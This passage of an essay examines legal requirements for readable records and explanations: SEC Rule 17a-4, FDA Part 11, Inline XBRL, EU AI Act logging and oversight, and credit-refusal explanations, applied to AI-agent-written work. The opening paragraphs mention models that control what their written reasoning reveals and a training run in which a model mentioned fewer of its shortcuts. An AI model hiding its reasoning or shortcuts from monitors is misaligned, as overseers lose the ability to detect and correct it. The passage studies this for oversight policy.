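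The disadvantage of testing is that the company gets the evidence only after it has paid for the model. Its staff would have strong reasons to decide that the test was unfair or that a partial fix was enough, because going back to another design could mean repeating the training. Models might also become slightly harder to monitor with each generation, so that nobody has clear evidence until companies depend on the new design. Supporters of testing reply that a company is more likely to abandon a design because of a measured failure than because of a forecast.

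Tests also cover only problems that somebody has thought to test for. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. Written reasoning can alert a reader to a problem that no test covers. A company that passes a test may also still fail to monitor its models in practice, as Anthropic did when it overlooked a break-in for months.

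The case for companies adopting both rules seems strong, because the design rule would prevent the most obvious loss of readable reasoning before training begins, and the tests could reveal losses that have other causes. Under a more modest proposal, companies would publish their monitoring results and an outside body would check their methods. They would have less reason to choose an easy test, because they wouldn't have to reach a pass mark. Any of these agreements would be hard to sustain if hidden reasoning makes models much better, since a company that kept its promise could fall behind one that didn't.

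Even if models had to reason in English, they might leave out something that matters. The model in Google's accidental run still wrote out its reasoning but mentioned fewer of its shortcuts.

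## Laws that require records and explanations people can read

Developers can choose whether to train their models to write clearly, but the law requires many companies to keep records that outsiders can read. Some of these laws apply to particular businesses, such as stockbrokers and drug makers. Others cover the design of AI systems or the reasons for decisions about people. Most of these laws predate coding agents and are often worded as if a person did the work.

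### Stockbrokers' records

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires US stockbrokers to preserve records such as lists of trades and customers' accounts. From 1997, brokers that kept these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. SEC (2022) lets them instead use an ordinary system with an audit trail from which they can recreate the original of any changed or deleted record.

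The text in force on eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations, requires the trail to include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action and, "if applicable", the identity of the individual responsible. The trail must also include anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and reliable.

The SEC's first draft required the individual's identity in every case. National Regulatory Services, a compliance firm, objected that the actor is often "an automated system or process rather than a natural person". The SEC then added "if applicable" to the requirement. It also deleted a reference to "operator entries" to make clear that the trail has to cover both automated and human actions.

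If an agent at a brokerage corrects the price of a trade, the audit trail must show the old price, the new one and the time. But no individual made the change, so on a plain reading the firm doesn't have to name one. The rule doesn't mention the model, the employee who started the agent or the person who gave it access. The requirement to record anything else that reliability depends on might cover some of these details, but a firm could reasonably disagree.

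The omission did less harm with older automation. A program that posts trades does the same thing every time, and the firm can usually find out who installed it. An agent may have decided for itself that the price was wrong, so an investigator would want to know what instructions it had and who gave them.

The rule may not help with that either, because the audit trail covers only the final version of each required record. In the SEC's example, a broker's system may update the data for its daily list of trades throughout the day, but the firm has to track changes only to the finished list. A brokerage could therefore comply without keeping an agent's working steps, unless another rule requires them.

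Brokers must be able to produce each record both in a human-readable format, which the SEC defines as one that a person can naturally read, and in an electronic format that works with commonly used software. A commenter asked the SEC to accept either, but the SEC required both. An examiner can't easily search or sort a printed copy of an enormous spreadsheet, but may prefer to read a policy manual on paper.

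"Human-readable" is a low standard here. A printout of 20,000 price corrections would meet it, even though no examiner would have time to understand them all.

### What the brokers' rule costs

The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) estimates that the average broker spends 254 hours a year preserving the records that every broker must keep. That time costs about $20,000 at the SEC's assumed rate of $78 an hour for a compliance clerk, and storage adds $5,000. Brokers with retail customers spend roughly another 1,620 hours on those customers' records.

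The choice of technology matters more for large firms. The SEC estimates that an unalterable system costs $1.2 million a year and that an audit-trail system at a large broker costs $120,000 a year. The first figure comes from trade associations that were asking the SEC to drop the old requirement, so it may be too high. The SEC doesn't estimate how many errors or frauds the records reveal, so we can't tell from these figures whether the rule is worth its cost.

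The unalterable copies were also rarely used. Many firms kept them only to comply with the rule and ran their business on other systems. According to the SEC, its examiners typically didn't ask for the unalterable copies unless they suspected tampering, and firms usually produced records from their working systems because those were easier to search. The new option lets a broker use one system for both business and compliance while still protecting the original records.

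### Drug makers' records and signatures

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for companies that keep required records electronically. Under 21 CFR Part 11 (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997), a company must be able to produce copies in both human-readable and electronic form. Its audit trail must record the time of "operator entries and actions", which is close to the wording the SEC dropped, and a change must not hide what was there before.

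Under Part 11, each electronic signature belongs to one individual, and nobody else may use it. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. An agent therefore can't have a signature, and an employee who lets an agent sign with their credentials breaks the rule.

An ordinary approval on GitHub would be less ambiguous if the signer stated what it meant. Someone who signs for "review" claims to have reviewed the record, while someone who signs for "responsibility" may have relied on a colleague. But neither signature is evidence that the signer understood the record.

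FDA guidance for clinical trials comes closer to explaining how to record an action that no person took. Cooley's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Use of Part 11 Electronic Systems* (2024) explains that the audit trail should link each piece of data to its "data originator", which can be a person, a computer system or a device. *Audit Trail Requirements for AI-Assisted Laboratory Systems*, from the trade magazine Lab Manager, goes further and says that records made by AI also need the model's version, a reference to the input data and the identity of the human reviewer. Part 11 doesn't list these details. According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), the FDA enforces some of Part 11's requirements for audit trails and copies selectively, but it doesn't extend this discretion to the underlying rules that require the records.

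### A drug maker that relied on AI agents

In April 2026 the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI for the first time, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). The FDA sent the warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small Michigan company that made homeopathic products. The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records (the instructions for making each product).

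Inspectors found that the company had sold its products without first validating the manufacturing process, or showing that it reliably produces what it should. The company replied that it hadn't known the law required validation because the AI agent's output never mentioned it. The FDA answered that if the company resumed production, an authorised person in its quality unit would have to review and clear any AI agent's output.

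AI was only one of the company's problems. Inspectors also saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. But the missing validation shows a weakness in any rule that simply requires human review. The agents' documents may have been readable, and a reviewer who didn't know about validation could have read every page without noticing it was missing.

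### One file for people and computers

A company that keeps one version of a record for people and another for computers has to make sure they agree. US public companies once filed a financial report for people to read and a separate file in XBRL, a language that labels each figure so that a program can tell revenue from profit. Someone could correct a number in one and forget to change it in the other.

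In 2018 the SEC began to replace the two files with Inline XBRL, which puts the labels inside the document that people read. Suppose a report gives its figures in thousands and shows March revenue as 403. A hidden label identifies the number as revenue and gives the month, the currency and the multiplier of 1,000. A program can then read 403,000 from the same digits that a person sees as 403.

The label can still be wrong. If its scale is wrongly set to millions, the program reads $403 million even though the page looks right. Similar errors were common at first. Debreceny and colleagues (2010), in *Does it add up?*, found that about a quarter of the earliest XBRL filings had some figures that didn't add up, often because a number had the wrong sign. Those companies still filed two versions. The inline format removes copying mistakes, but a wrong sign, scale or label can remain, so somebody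 has to check the labels too.

Inline XBRL also covers only the reported figures. An investor can see what a number is supposed to mean but, unlike the manager with the revenue spreadsheet, can't trace it to the underlying sales and refunds.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as their records. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit and policing. Five articles concern logs, instructions and oversight:

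| Article | Main duty | What people must be able to understand |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | Nothing specific |
| 13 | The provider supplies clear instructions and designs the system so that its users can interpret the output | The instructions and the output |
| 14 | People can oversee the system, override it and stop it | Its abilities, limits and output |
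| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Nothing specific |
| 26 | The organisation using the system assigns competent overseers, monitors it and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Enough to follow the instructions and notice problems |

None of these articles requires readable code, readable logs or a readable record of every calculation. Article 13 comes closest to requiring readable logs, because the instructions must describe, where relevant, how the system's users can collect, store and interpret them. A log made entirely of numeric codes could be acceptable if it came with a tool for interpreting the codes.

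Article 14 requires more of the people overseeing a system than of the work it produces. Overseers must be able to spot signs of malfunction and disregard a result, and they should stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on machines. Article 26 adds that they need competence, training, authority and support. These conditions are sensible, since a reviewer who can't stop a release has little reason to read carefully. But the Act doesn't set a detection rate or a minimum review time.

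Its most specific rule on human checks covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must identify the people who verified each result. With some exceptions for public authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The Act's technical documentation, which regulators can inspect, may be more useful to an investigator than the logs. It must describe the system's general logic and its main design choices, including the reasons and assumptions behind them. If an agent guessed a rule while building a credit-scoring system, the guess should appear there.

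Most agent-written software falls outside these duties. The revenue pipeline isn't on the list of high-risk uses, whether a person or an agent wrote it. It's also unclear whether the Act's definition of AI covers a simple program whose fixed rules came from an agent, because the preamble excludes systems that follow rules defined only by people.

The six-month minimum is also too short for many audits, though another law may require the company to keep its logs for longer.

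Nobody yet knows how well the duties work. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

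### Explaining a refusal of credit

People who are refused credit usually want to know why, and seeing the program wouldn't tell most of them. The EU's highest court considered what explanation they are entitled to in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian phone company had turned down a customer, known as CK, because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The data the agency disclosed to her showed very good creditworthiness, according to heise online's *ECJ*, so it didn't explain the refusal.

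According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), EU data protection law requires the company responsible in such cases to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The person must be able to understand from this which of their data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that the court said a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough either. Both the algorithm and such a description would be too hard to follow for someone who wants to challenge the decision.

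The court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender's program starts everyone at 540 points, adds 10 for each year at the same address and requires 600 for a loan. An applicant who has lived at an address for two years scores 560, so the lender refuses. To explain this usefully, the lender would tell the applicant that the program counted time at the address and that six years would have been enough.

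This explanation helps even if nobody can read the program. An applicant who has actually lived there for 12 years would see that the lender had the wrong data. If the lender has kept the version of the program that made the decision, it can also check the explanation by running that version again with six years in place of two.

However, a real score may depend on hundreds of facts, and many different changes could turn a refusal into an acceptance, so a lender could mention only the least embarrassing one. An explanation could also be clear but false. *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), written to advise the court, discusses how to verify that the information is accurate and consistent with the rating.

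Companies often argue that an explanation would give away trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company must then give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't bar access in every case that involves a trade secret.

US law requires less. When a lender refuses credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle the applicant to a notice of the main reasons. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the notice could give the reason as "length of residence".

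A notice that names only length of residence as a reason takes less work to write and still tells the applicant where to look for a mistake. It wouldn't reveal that the lender thought the applicant had moved in two years ago, or that six years would have been enough. Lenders must give the actual reasons even when their connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious, so a lender whose program is too complex for the lender to identify those reasons can't comply by offering plausible ones.

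### Evidence that a court can understand

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless.

An injured person who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require either side to present its evidence "in an easily accessible and easily understandable manner", if the cost and effort are proportionate. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court can also presume a defect in some other cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

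Under this approach, a company needs to explain its software only when someone has a serious reason to ask. That avoids paying for explanations that nobody will read, but if no one at the company ever understood the software, its staff may be unable to find out why it works as it does by the time someone asks. The presumption of a defect gives companies a financial reason to keep better records from the start.

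The directive protects individuals, mainly against injury and damage to private property or data, so it wouldn't help a company whose agent-written pipeline misreported its revenue.

### Whether existing law fits software that nobody reviewed

Stanford Law School argues that existing law doesn't fit companies such as StrongDM, where people neither write nor review the code. Product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties all developed on the assumption that someone had looked at the work, so it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI company or the seller should be responsible for an error.

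Customers and auditors also lack an agreed way to judge such software, and the seller's contract probably contains the same "as is" disclaimer that software companies have used for decades. A confident seller could instead offer a warranty tied to its test results, but according to the essay, no one has. Insurers don't know how to price the risk, and investors would see the warranty as extra liability.

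Its argument about liability is weaker in Europe than in the US. Under the new directive, an injured person doesn't have to show that a reviewer was careless, so liability doesn't depend on whether there was a reviewer. The FDA likewise held Purolea responsible for documents that agents had written. Business customers have less protection, because the directive doesn't cover their losses, and disclaimers often limit what they can recover under a contract.

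Holding the seller liable also doesn't show what went wrong. The larger concern in the essay is that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent that but doesn't specify which records to keep.

### The case against requiring all work to be readable

A law requiring that people be able to read everything an agent delivers would demand an enormous amount of reading and, if applied strictly, would forbid some of the most reliable work. At the recommended rate, one person would need nearly five years to inspect OpenAI's million-line codebase, and most of the code would have changed by then. Nobody can read the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a reasonable time, but computers have checked every step.

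Companies could also comply without improving anything. Brokers spent years paying for unalterable copies that examiners rarely requested. If the law required a plain-English summary of each change, agents could produce thousands of summaries a day and employees could approve them without reading them. STOC's requirement that authors explain their papers on video tests people directly, but even that works only if somebody watches the videos.

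The most serious objection is that the readable version may differ from the code that runs. If the law required an English description of the revenue pipeline, an inspector might rely on the refund rule it describes and approve figures that the code had calculated by a different rule. Without the description, the inspector might have recalculated a refund and found the error.

These objections are strong against a rule that covers everything, but much weaker against the narrower duties already in force. A lender, for example, has to explain a specific refusal to the applicant, who has good reason to read the explanation and may know facts the lender doesn't. It is therefore more promising to require readability at the particular points where an identifiable person needs to understand something to act.

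### What a requirement for agents would have to specify

A law that requires readable records should set a result that someone can test. When the SEC revised Rule 17a-4, some commenters wanted it to require only appropriate systems and controls. The SEC refused because that wouldn't set a specific outcome. Under the rule it adopted, an examiner can ask for the original of an altered record and see whether the broker produces it. A rule that an agent's work must be "transparent" would be as hard to test as the one the commenters wanted. A better rule might require that an accountant who had no part in building the revenue pipeline be able to recalculate any month's figure from the stored records within a working day.

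Existing rules suggest answers to most of the other details:

| What to specify | Where a model exists | Possible rule for the revenue pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Who must understand the record | The EU ruling on credit decisions | An accountant who doesn't program |
| What the company keeps | Rule 17a-4 and the AI Act's documentation | Each run's inputs, exchange rates and code version, with the reasons for each rule |
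| Who did the work | FDA guidance on data originators | The agent, its model version and the person responsible for it |
| What an approval means | Part 11 | "I compared the refund rule with our accounting policy" |
| How the readable version stays accurate | Inline XBRL | One stored rule generates both the code and the workbook |
| How long records last | Rule 17a-4, which sets six years for ledgers | Six years |
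| When to write a full explanation | The Product Liability Directive | When an auditor or director questions a figure |

The person responsible needs the most careful definition, because Rule 17a-4 leaves a gap on this point. The employee who owns the pipeline would be a better choice than whoever started the agent, since a pipeline that runs automatically at 02:00 may have no such person. To be more than someone to blame, that employee would also need the competence, time and authority to stop a release, as the AI Act requires for overseers.

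Laws should also require someone to use the records before anything goes wrong. The FDA, for example, requires a drug company's quality unit to review each batch's production records before release. For the revenue pipeline, an accountant could recalculate a few transactions of each kind before the figure goes to the board. In March, checking a single €100 refund would have revealed the currency error, because the pipeline had subtracted $105 instead of the $110 given by the accounting policy.
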